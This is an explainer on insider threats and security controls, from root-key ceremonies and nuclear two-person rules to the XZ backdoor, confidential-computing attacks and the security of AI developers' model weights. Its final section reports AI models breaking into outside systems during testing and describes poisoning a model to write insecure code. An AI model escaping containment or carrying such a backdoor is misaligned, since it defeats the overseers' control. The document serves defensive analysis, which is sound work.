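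5. The HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day period. Each signature lasts 21 days, so they overlap.
6. The team seals everything in new bags and locks it away.

Witnesses initial each step on a printed script and note the time, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) shows. IANA also publishes scripts and streams ceremonies live, so outsiders can check that the people in the room followed the script.

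If every HSM failed, IANA would need its encrypted backups. Seven more volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts them, and any five shares are enough. Adi Shamir published the usual way to make such shares in 1979. It is easiest to understand when only two shares are needed. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets a different point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. When five shares are needed, the scheme uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

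### When the ceremony went wrong

On 11 February 2020, the day before a scheduled ceremony in California, a lock on one of the safes failed during maintenance. *Drilling for the KSK* (APNIC, 2020), written by one of the crypto officers, describes how a locksmith expected to drill the safe open in a few hours but took two days. Three officers could stay on, and the ceremony took place on 15 February. The delay did no harm, because IANA holds each ceremony well before anyone needs the signatures.

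Two months later, the pandemic caused a harder problem because the officers couldn't travel. According to RIPE Labs, four of them transferred their credentials to IANA staff, who acted for them while they took part remotely. The team signed nine months of keys instead of three to put off the next ceremony. This kept DNSSEC working, but for one day IANA's staff held credentials that were meant to be a check on their own actions.

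The written rules allow something similar. If officers can't attend before signatures expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the deposit boxes on camera. Staff could then use the smart cards inside, because IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets every card's PIN to 11223344 and publishes it. So a group of staff with the combinations to both safes and approval to enter could probably use the key without any outsider, but they would leave drilled boxes and broken seals behind. The officers are therefore better at preventing secret misuse than misuse in general, which fits the policy's statement that "undetected" theft or use of the key is completely unacceptable.

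IANA (2026) reports that the root key's controls have passed sixteen consecutive annual audits without exceptions. This is good evidence that staff follow the procedures, but weaker evidence that the procedures would stop a determined group of insiders, and no such group is known to have tested them.

### The 2026 change of root key

IANA replaced the root key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time. It had planned to replace the key every three years, but the pandemic delayed the work. It then generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because moving to new HSMs required a different one. ICANN reported in July that more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report which keys they trust had adopted the new key.

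Four days after the change, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated problems, including with mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu Linux and with a home router whose software contained only the old key.

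The change isn't finished. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key to be revoked on 11 January 2027 and removed on 22 March. Resolvers will still trust the old key until it is revoked, so IANA has to guard both keys until then.

ICANN plans to generate the next key in 2027 using ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. It proposed this in February 2026, months before AI companies disclosed weaknesses in algorithms they haven't named. If those algorithms include ones based on elliptic curves, ICANN will have to reconsider its plan.

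### Two-person control of nuclear weapons

The US Defense Department's rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone can reach a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised step, so a guard who doesn't understand the work can't serve as the second person.

Launching a Minuteman missile, which sits in an underground silo, adds more layers. Public accounts by former launch officers describe the procedure:

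1. Two officers in a launch centre receive an order and decode it separately.
2. They compare it with sealed codes from a safe that has two padlocks. Each officer knows the combination to only one.
3. They enter an unlocking code that arrived with the order. They don't have this code beforehand.
4. They turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.
5. A crew in a second launch centre normally has to do the same before any missile launches.

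Two-person control doesn't help if an entire unit turns disloyal or a thief takes the weapon. In 1960 members of a US congressional committee visited NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. These *permissive action links* keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, which a higher command releases only when it authorises use.

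A short code is enough if the lock limits guesses. Without a limit, a thief who could try a four-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 possibilities in 28 hours. If the code has six digits and the lock disables the weapon after, say, five wrong tries, the thief's chance of guessing it is five in a million.

Anderson's textbook lists two conditions besides authorisation. The weapon's sensors must detect the conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a launch, and the officer in command must signal a clear intent to use it. None of these checks applies to the decision to launch, which the US president can make alone. The officers below confirm only that the order is genuine.

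People who have to be ready to launch missiles within minutes tend to resent anything that might stop them. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and scholar of nuclear command, wrote that the Air Force kept the Minuteman unlocking codes set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code to enable a missile. The public record doesn't settle the dispute. A trivial code would have been far more serious than IANA's published PIN, because the code was supposed to stop the crews themselves.

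The best-documented failure resulted from carelessness, not disloyalty. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber in place of unarmed ones. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. Investigators found that several teams in a row had skipped the required checks or done them incompletely. Each team could assume another had done them, so adding more teams would not necessarily have helped.

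### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Three leaks of classified documents tested the same kinds of control in ordinary offices.

| | Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Edward Snowden, 2013 | Jack Teixeira, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | Contractor for the NSA in Hawaii, formerly a system administrator | Computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard |
| Controls that existed | Vetting, a separate Secret network, restrictions on USB drives | Vetting, compartments, logs | Vetting, a secure building, a rule against reading intelligence without needing it |
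| How the leaker got around them | Copied files to rewritable CDs, which analysts could still use | Used an administrator's broad access and collected files automatically | Read and printed documents on shifts with little supervision |
| What was missing | Compartments for diplomatic cables; an alarm for bulk downloads | A second person for administrators' actions; up-to-date monitoring at the Hawaii site | Checks on printing; supervisors who reported what they saw |
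| What changed | Limits on writing to discs and drives; a national task force on insider threats | Two-person rule for administrators; plans to cut their number by 90 percent | Officers responsible for Top Secret material; more detection of phones in secure rooms |

Air gaps and encryption didn't stop any of the three leakers, because they had legitimate accounts. Vetting failed too, despite warning signs. Manning's superiors had seen her behave erratically before and during her deployment. The Air Force's inspector general found that Teixeira's supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need and told him to stop, but didn't report it properly. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

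Two-person control would have been the best defence against Snowden, because administrators take few enough critical actions for a colleague to check them. The NSA announced such a rule, but in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency still hadn't fully introduced two-person access to its data centres. It also hadn't consistently locked its server racks or effectively reduced the number of people with special privileges.

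An analyst who reads hundreds of documents a week can't have a second person check each one, so a limit on volume suits that work better. Manning took about 250,000 diplomatic cables. At a limit of 200 a day, copying them would have taken almost three and a half years. The same limit would have done little against Teixeira, who needed at most a few hundred documents to cause serious harm. The useful controls against him were narrower compartments and a second person's approval for printing.

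### The Multics trapdoor

An insider who writes or distributes software can attack customers without stealing anything, because they will install the malicious code themselves. Karger and Schell recall in *Thirty Years Later* how they demonstrated this in the early 1970s as Air Force officers testing Multics.

The two officers practised on a duplicate machine, then changed a small routine in the most privileged part of Multics on the development system at MIT. If a caller supplied a secret 72-bit password, the routine would read or write any word of the system's memory. For everyone else it worked normally, so ordinary testing had practically no chance of finding the change. Multics recorded when each file had last changed, and staff checked those dates, but the officers reset them.

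They wrote in their 1974 report that this *trapdoor* took 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. They briefed Honeywell, the manufacturer, which removed it. But they had also put a second, deliberately harmless change into the version for Honeywell's next machine, and Honeywell shipped it to its customers, including the Pentagon. They hinted at this change in the report, but nobody found it for about a year, until auditors at General Motors noticed a strange error message.

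### Thompson's compiler

The officers had changed the compiled program, not the source code that programmers read. A customer could remove such a trapdoor by recompiling the system from source. Their report pointed out that an attacker could defeat this by corrupting the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built such a compiler and described it in a 1984 lecture:

1. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and inserted a secret password into it.
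2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions.
3. He compiled this version, then deleted the additions from the source.

The source was now clean, but the compiler binary put the trapdoor back every time anyone rebuilt the compiler. To counter this threat, the Orange Book's highest class, A1, required developers to build new versions from source with a strictly controlled compiler, which helps only if that compiler was clean to begin with.

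David Wheeler's method, *diverse double-compiling*, can check that. The owner compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that contains different instructions from the suspect but should behave the same way. The owner then compiles the same source again with both the suspect and the new compiler. The two outputs match bit for bit unless the suspect inserts a trapdoor that the second compiler lacks. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and the outputs matched.

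Such comparisons need *reproducible builds*, in which the same source always produces exactly the same program. Developers have to remove accidental differences, such as the time of compilation. Several organisations can then build a program separately, and an attacker would have to corrupt all of their machines to go unnoticed. A *signed build* shows only that the holder of a particular key released it, and the signature is valid even if that person is the attacker.

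### The XZ backdoor

In 2024, an attack on XZ Utils, a compression package that comes with most versions of Linux, got past most of these defences. One tired volunteer maintained the package. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and released two versions with a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely.

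Jia Tan hid the attack code in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it appeared only in the packaged source that Linux distributors downloaded, not in the public repository, where other programmers might have read them. Review failed because Jia Tan was one of the reviewers. The signatures were genuine, so checking them would not have exposed the attack. Diverse compilation couldn't have helped, because the malicious code was in the packaged source, not the compiler. Reproducible builds would have copied the backdoor if everyone had started from that package.

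Comparing the package with the repository would have exposed the extra instructions, although such packages often contain additional files for innocent reasons. Building directly from the repository would have left the backdoor inactive. Jia Tan could then have tried to put the instructions in the repository, but someone would have been more likely to read them there.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins on his test machine were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable versions that most servers run. As with Multics, the attackers' mistake exposed the backdoor. Requiring two people to approve every change and release would have made the attack harder, but XZ didn't have two independent people to do it.

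## Phones and cloud servers

A modern phone or cloud server contains millions of lines of code from thousands of people, including volunteers like the one who maintained XZ. Nobody has verified all of it. The makers of the best products instead control which software can start, make the remaining bugs harder to exploit, and keep their own staff away from customers' data.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

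*Verified boot* means that a device checks each piece of software before running it:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs the boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip along with a public key or its hash.
2. The boot ROM loads the next program, the bootloader, from ordinary storage and uses the key to check its signature. If the signature is wrong, the device refuses to start.
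3. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way.
4. On an iPhone, the operating system then checks the signature on each app.

Verified boot prevents a phone from starting if an attacker has altered the operating system in storage. It doesn't stop someone from breaking into a system that is already running, though restarting usually removes malware that exists only in memory.

Old software is a harder problem, because its signature is still valid after someone finds a flaw in it. An attacker could reinstall the old version and use the flaw. AMD's server processors limit the damage by giving each version of their firmware, the chip's own built-in software, a different key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the method. Each chip has a secret seed *s*, and H is a hash function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. In simplified form,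 version *v*, a number from 0 to 255, receives

key(*v*) = H applied 255 − *v* times to *s*.

Version 10 gets the seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 gets it hashed 244 times. Anyone with version 11's key can hash it once more to find version 10's, but finding version 11's key from version 10's would mean reversing H. An attacker who breaks into old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to impersonate newer firmware.

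The chip uses such a key for *attestation*, a signed statement from hardware about which software is running on it. A security processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the result, and a remote customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft, describes using attestation to protect encrypted data in the cloud. The customer keeps the decryption key on a separate server, which releases it only after an attestation report shows that approved software is running on genuine hardware. If the cloud company swapped the software, it would not receive the key and could not decrypt the data.

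Attestation identifies software without showing that it is safe. A server with the XZ backdoor could have produced a perfectly genuine report.

Shen and Qin also broke the whole chain on EPYC Milan, the first AMD processors to use these versioned keys. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to take over the security processor and extract the seed, without physical access. Anyone with the seed can forge a report for any firmware version, including the newest. AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action because it had already disclosed the flaw. This answer is weak because the versioned keys were supposed to keep flaws in old firmware from undermining trust in new firmware.

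### Memory-safe languages and Tock

Signed software can still contain bugs, and the most useful to attackers are memory errors. In a *buffer overflow*, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. In a *use-after-free*, it keeps using memory it has released, which may now hold something else. The C language allows both kinds of error.

Rust prevents nearly all such errors. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data. At any moment, either one part may change the data or several may read it, and no part can keep a reference to data that no longer exists. The compiler rejects programs that break these rules before they run, so most of the protection doesn't slow them down.

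Tock is an operating system written in Rust for chips with around 100 kilobytes of memory. Schuermann, Campbell and colleagues (2025), who help develop it, report in *Tock* that the system runs on tens of millions of computers. Many of these are the security chips that check a laptop's or server's software at start-up, so a bug in Tock could undermine everything that loads afterwards.

Tock's device drivers and other extensions, called capsules, must use only the part of Rust that the compiler can check. A faulty capsule can still freeze or crash the kernel, but it can't read another capsule's data. Apps can be written in any language, including C, because the hardware keeps them apart. The kernel takes the memory it needs to serve an app from that app's own share, so one app can't leave the others without memory.

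Some code has to control the hardware directly, and Rust requires programmers to mark it "unsafe" because the compiler can't check it fully. The amount of unsafe code in Tock's kernel has stayed about the same for a decade while the kernel has grown. Mistakes at the edge of the safe code still caused problems. In early versions, an app could share the same memory with the kernel twice, which gave the kernel two ways to change the data when the compiler assumed there was only one. The team had to change how Tock represents shared memory.

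Rust also doesn't check whether a program's logic is correct. Schuermann and colleagues found many subtle logic bugs in the code for timers and memory protection, and they are now exploring formal verification for those parts.

### Memory tagging

Apple writes new code in Swift, another memory-safe language, but it can't quickly replace all the older code in an iPhone. In September 2025, it introduced a defence for that code with the iPhone 17. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how this defence (MIE) builds on a technique from the chip designer Arm.

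The phone gives each small block of memory a secret tag. Each pointer, the address a program uses to reach a block, carries that block's tag. The processor compares the two tags at each access and stops the program if they differ. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next fails. A block also gets a new tag when the phone reuses it, so an old pointer no longer works.

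Arm's tags have four bits, so an attacker who guesses has about a 1-in-16 chance of being right. An attack that needs three independent guesses would work about once in 4,096 (16³) tries, and nearly every failure would crash the program and leave a record.

Attackers therefore try to learn the tags through side channels. Researchers showed this was possible on Google's Pixel phones, because the processor's timing depended on whether a tag was right. Apple says it designed its chips so that tags can't affect timing this way.

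Checking tags takes chip space, memory and time. To reduce this overhead, Apple first sorts data of different types into separate 16-kilobyte pages, then uses tags to separate small blocks of the same type. Neither step stops an overflow that stays inside one block, though Apple says such bugs are very rare.

Apple's attack team spent five years trying to defeat MIE. It couldn't rebuild any of the earlier real-world attacks it tried, even after substituting new bugs for the ones MIE blocked. This is useful evidence that MIE resists known attack methods, but Apple was judging its own product, and attackers had not yet had a reason to develop new ones against it.

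### Servers that staff can't log in to

A cloud company's administrators can usually log in to its servers, and so can anyone who steals their passwords. On AWS's Nitro servers, introduced in 2017, staff can't log in or read customers' data in memory. They can only send a limited set of maintenance commands, which the system logs. As a result, engineers can't examine a rare fault on the machine where it occurs and have to reproduce it on separate test hardware with the customer's help.

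AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to check these claims. *AWS Nitro System API & Security Claims* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review. NCC found no design gaps that would undermine AWS's claims, according to Liguori in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. A design review reveals little about coding errors, and customers can't repeat it for the server they rent.

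AWS has since added a formally verified component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proof shows that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data. The proof covers the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and AWS is extending it to others. It assumes that the Rust compiler is correct, whereas the proofs for the strongest versions of seL4 do not assume a correct compiler. The component runs only on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors.

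Apple went further in letting outsiders check its servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system, launched in 2024, that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose log, and they create new storage keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. A request reaches them as follows:

1. Apple records the hash of each software release in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
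2. The servers attest to the software they are running.
3. The iPhone compares their reports with the log and encrypts its request so that only a few matching servers can read it.
4. An outside company relays the request, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.

To spy on users by changing the software, Apple would have to put the malicious version in the public log. Apple publishes the software within 90 days, so researchers might not be able to examine that version immediately. They mostly get compiled programs, which are harder to read than source code, plus the source code for some critical parts.

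| | AWS Nitro | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can inspect | Design papers and NCC's review; AWS plans to open the verified component's code and proofs to third parties | Every production release, with tools for testing it on a Mac |
| What users can check | Software in Nitro Enclaves, isolated areas that customers set up themselves | The software on each server, which the phone checks automatically |
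| Other assurance | Limits on staff access in the service terms, according to AWS (2026) | Rewards of up to $1 million for breaking it, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* |

Nitro has the stronger proof, but Private Cloud Compute gives outsiders better evidence about what software its servers are running. Its users still have to trust Apple's hardware, because Apple makes the chips and certifies the servers, although an outside observer monitors part of the certification.

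In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that parts which could leak user data must have attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen key isn't enough to fake a server. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections when it announced the expansion.

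### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* means running code in memory that the processor shields from the machine's owner and operating system. A customer can then rent a server without trusting the cloud company's hypervisor, which can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it runs.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain AMD's version and are clear about its limits, though they work for a company in this field. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Encryption alone wouldn't stop a hostile hypervisor from swapping one encrypted page for another or restoring an old one, so the processor also keeps a table of each page's owner and checks it whenever software uses memory.

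The hypervisor can still switch off the virtual machine, and timing can leak some information to it. Customers also have to trust AMD, their own software and whoever has physical custody of the server. In most clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor also owns the building, so customers who distrust its administrators still have to trust its technicians.

Researchers tested that trust in 2025. The memory chips are outside the processor, and data travels between the two over wires called the memory bus. Two teams built *interposers*, small circuit boards that fit between the memory and the motherboard.

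| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5, which newer servers use |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Limited access to the motherboard | Access to the motherboard and control of the operating system |
| Result | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Forged Intel attestation; secret keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

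KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers developed Battering RAM, says maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Intel and AMD had responded to an earlier attack by the same team with software fixes, including a check of the memory at start-up. The board used in Battering RAM behaves normally during that check and interferes with the memory later.

The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) only reads traffic on the memory bus. It works because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the bus can notice repeated values and work out what some of them are. An older Intel design avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the newer one can protect a terabyte. An earlier estimate put the cost of equipment for watching the bus at about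 $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

Both companies had excluded such attacks from their threat models, and a guarded data centre keeps most attackers away from the motherboard. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the owner of the machine. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation. An operation at RAND's OC4 level could recruit a technician and easily afford the equipment.

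Good guards at the customer's data centre aren't enough, because Chuang and colleagues could use a key from one Intel machine to sign false reports for any other. They ran unprotected programs and still passed checks, including NVIDIA's attestation for its own chips. Customers can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from listed processors in known, guarded places. Intel has said it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update.

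### What it costs to break into an iPhone

Attackers usually have to combine several flaws in an *exploit chain* to take over a phone. Apple says the chains in commercial spyware cost millions of dollars. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way into iPhones. In late 2025 Apple doubled its top reward for reporting such a chain to $2 million, and bonuses can raise it above $5 million.

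These figures are good evidence that breaking into an updated iPhone takes rare skill, but a buyer can reuse an exploit chain and then pass it on to others.

Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits that form five chains against iOS versions 13 to 17.2.1. SecurityWeek reports that Russian state hackers used it against Ukrainians. Criminals later got hold of it, and *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones* (Underhill, 2026) describes its use to steal cryptocurrency data. Researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *Coruna* (2026) suspect a market in "second hand" exploits.

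Another kit, DarkSword, combined six flaws to attack versions 18.4 to 18.7. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* lists targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. According to Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026), a version leaked onto the internet a week after researchers identified it. The leak made an attack that once required a large budget available to almost anyone.

In 2025 Apple wrote that no widespread malware attack had ever succeeded against the iPhone. The security company iVerify calls Coruna the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iPhones. Thousands of phones are a tiny share of the more than one billion in use, so the two companies disagree partly about what counts as "widespread". But ordinary owners can no longer assume that these tools are used only against people whom spies have chosen to target.

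Coruna didn't work on the latest version of iOS. It also stopped running when it detected Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off features attackers often exploit.

### Frozen or frequently updated

The iPhone cases are a strong argument for installing updates. Google reported DarkSword's flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all of them by version 26.3. A certified system can't always be updated so quickly, because its certificate covers one version. If its owner installs only certified versions, and a new one comes out every two years, a flaw that becomes public at a random time stays unpatched for a year on average.

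Updates can also introduce new flaws, and whoever controls the signing key can send malicious software to every device. Each update that fixes a flaw increases the risk for people who don't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

An older system can be safer than a newer one if it predates a flaw. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) describes a bug that could let a virtual machine take over its host. The bug first appeared in a recent version of the Linux kernel. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, listed its newest release as affected but not the four before it.

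Whether to freeze a system's software or keep updating it depends mostly on how much code the system has and what it exposes to attackers. Freezing makes sense for a smart card that accepts a few simple commands, provided its owner can replace the card. A phone has to interpret web pages, pictures and messages from strangers, so its owner should expect new flaws and install fixes quickly.

One system can use both approaches. A small, verified core can stay the same for years while the larger programs around it change every month, because a bug in those programs can't bypass the core. A public log like Apple's also makes updates safer, because it stops the vendor from secretly sending one user different software.

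### AI and the search for flaws

AI has sped up the search for flaws. In spring 2026 the security company Calif used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model that weakened HAWK, to attack an M5 Mac with MIE switched on. Apple had spent five years building MIE. A researcher found the bugs on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May.

The attack was on a Mac, not an iPhone, and it wasn't remote, since the attacker had to be running a program on the machine already. Calif says the AI model, Mythos, found the bugs quickly because they were of known kinds, but that getting past MIE required human experts. The result still undermines part of the case for MIE, which was supposed to make exploits slow and expensive to develop.

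Linux has also had a series of serious flaws. In September 2026 the researcher Asim Manizada published working exploits for four bugs that each let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. According to The Hacker News' *Public Exploits Released for Four Linux Kernel Flaws That Enable Local Root* (2026), Manizada had reported the bugs in mid-July, and the kernel's developers fixed them before he published the exploits. Whether or not AI helped find these bugs, they show that Linux still has many flaws for AI to find.

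Defenders can use the same tools, and small systems benefit most. Heiser estimates that Linux's 20 million lines contain tens of thousands of bugs, which is at least one per thousand lines. At that rate, Linux has 20,000 bugs and a kernel of 10,000 lines has ten. If AI helps developers remove 99 percent of them, Linux still has 200, while the small kernel probably has none. This assumes that new code doesn't add new bugs, which is more realistic for a small kernel that rarely changes.

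Unused features are also worth removing. The virtual-machine flaw works only with an experimental option that is off by default, and ordinary users can exploit three of Manizada's four bugs only if another optional feature is on.

Memory-safe languages and proofs should hold up better than defences that only make bugs harder to exploit, such as memory tagging. An attacker with cheap, skilled AI labour can keep trying to get around tagging, but won't find a buffer overflow in code where the language or a proof rules it out. AI-written proofs are making such code cheaper to produce. Tagging is still worthwhile for the large body of old code that nobody will rewrite soon.

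Fast updates also matter more, because attackers may need only days to turn a published fix into an exploit. Boot ROMs are the hardest case, since nobody can patch them after the chip leaves the factory. They are also small, so they are among the best places to spend money on a formal proof.

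## What AI developers must protect and how well they do it now

Most of the systems described so far protect something small, such as an encryption key, or do a job that rarely changes, such as flying an aircraft. The companies that develop the largest AI models have neither advantage, because they must protect enormous files that thousands of processors use at once, and they change their software all the time.

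### What there is to steal or sabotage

| Asset | What it includes | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained model itself | A finished model, without the cost of training it or the developer's restrictions |
| Research ideas | Training methods, results of experiments, plans | Shortcuts to a rival model |
| Training data | Text, pictures and examples written by experts | Costly material for training, and any private information in it |
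| Users' data | Questions, uploaded files and answers | Business secrets and intelligence about people and governments |
| Integrity of the model | Weights and training data that nobody has tampered with | Influence over everyone who uses the model, or a ruined training run |

Stolen weights are in one way a worse loss than a stolen key, because the developer can't cancel them. A bank can make a stolen key useless by replacing it, but a stolen model works for as long as the thief has computers to run it on. The thief also avoids an investment of billions of dollars, as Georgakopoulos (2026) points out in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*. On the developer's servers, filters can block a request for help with a biological weapon, and the company can close the account. A thief can run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. The copy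 loses commercial value as better models appear, but it stays dangerous if it could help someone build a weapon.

Research ideas are easier to steal because an employee can memorize them. Developers also have secrets that aren't about AI, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found while testing their models. Any intelligence agency that has recorded encrypted traffic would want to know those weaknesses.

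An attacker who can change a model's training data or weights may be able to do harm without stealing anything. They could, for example, train the model to write insecure code whenever it works for a particular company. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a policy framework that classes malicious changes to weights as critical safety incidents, alongside theft.

Sabotage can also be mistaken for an ordinary hardware fault. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, SP 800-239) explains that some defective chips pass the factory's tests and then silently produce wrong results, which can spoil a model's training. It also cites research in which Rowhammer attacks on AI chips made models much less accurate. Other attackers may want to stop the work altogether. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report warning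 that relatively cheap attacks could disable top AI data centres for months.

### Why an AI cluster is hard to secure

Developers split each large model across many accelerators, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. During training, tens of thousands of accelerators may exchange results after every step, often by writing directly into memory on other machines. A cross-domain guard that inspected every message would slow training drastically. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study of training centres by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that these links lack the inspection points that ordinary security standards rely on. An attacker who takes over one machine may therefore already be past most of the defences.

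In the largest clusters, hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour, and one failure can halt a training run that takes weeks. Developers therefore regularly save *checkpoints*, copies of the unfinished model from which they can restart. A thief could steal any of these copies. A developer who saved one every hour during a 90-day run, and kept them all, would have 2,160 to guard. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Clusters move files of that size all the time, so an unauthorized copy is easy to miss.

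The software in a training cluster comes from many companies and volunteers, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that developers often adopt new tools before anyone has worked out how to secure them. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a popular framework for training models, with a malicious package called torchtriton. Little of the cluster's software stays the same for years, so proofs and high-level certificates suit most of it poorly.

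Each server also contains a *baseboard management controller*, a small computer that lets administrators restart the machine or change its firmware remotely. It runs independently of the operating system, so an attacker who controls it can bypass the operating system's defences. Malware in the firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a break-in at this level can spread across a whole cluster.

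A developer can't keep the weights in one secure location, because serving customers quickly requires copies in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies. Encrypting the stored files isn't enough, because the accelerators need the weights in usable form to generate each word. Some developers also train one model at several sites at once, which gives attackers long-distance links to tap.

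Many people need access too. If 1,000 people could each copy the weights without help, and even one in 1,000 people were disloyal, there would be about a 63 percent chance that the group included at least one disloyal person. Contractors add to the number of people with access. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key for using its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used models outside their assigned work, and the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

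Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, because they act on their own inside the company's systems. In July 2026, developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports this about OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms it for Claude. The threat model should therefore include the model itself.

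### Losing a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, someone asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The technique is legitimate, and developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but they object when a competitor uses it to copy their models.

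On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling frontier AI models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the news site MeriTalk, the agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models.

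Even if a developer keeps a model's weights secure, it gives away a little of the model's ability with every useful answer, because each one is also an example of how to answer well. The developer can't withhold the answers, since customers pay for them. A hardware security module can sign a billion payments without giving away its key, because cryptographers designed the signatures to reveal practically nothing about it. Nobody has designed a language model whose useful answers reveal so little.

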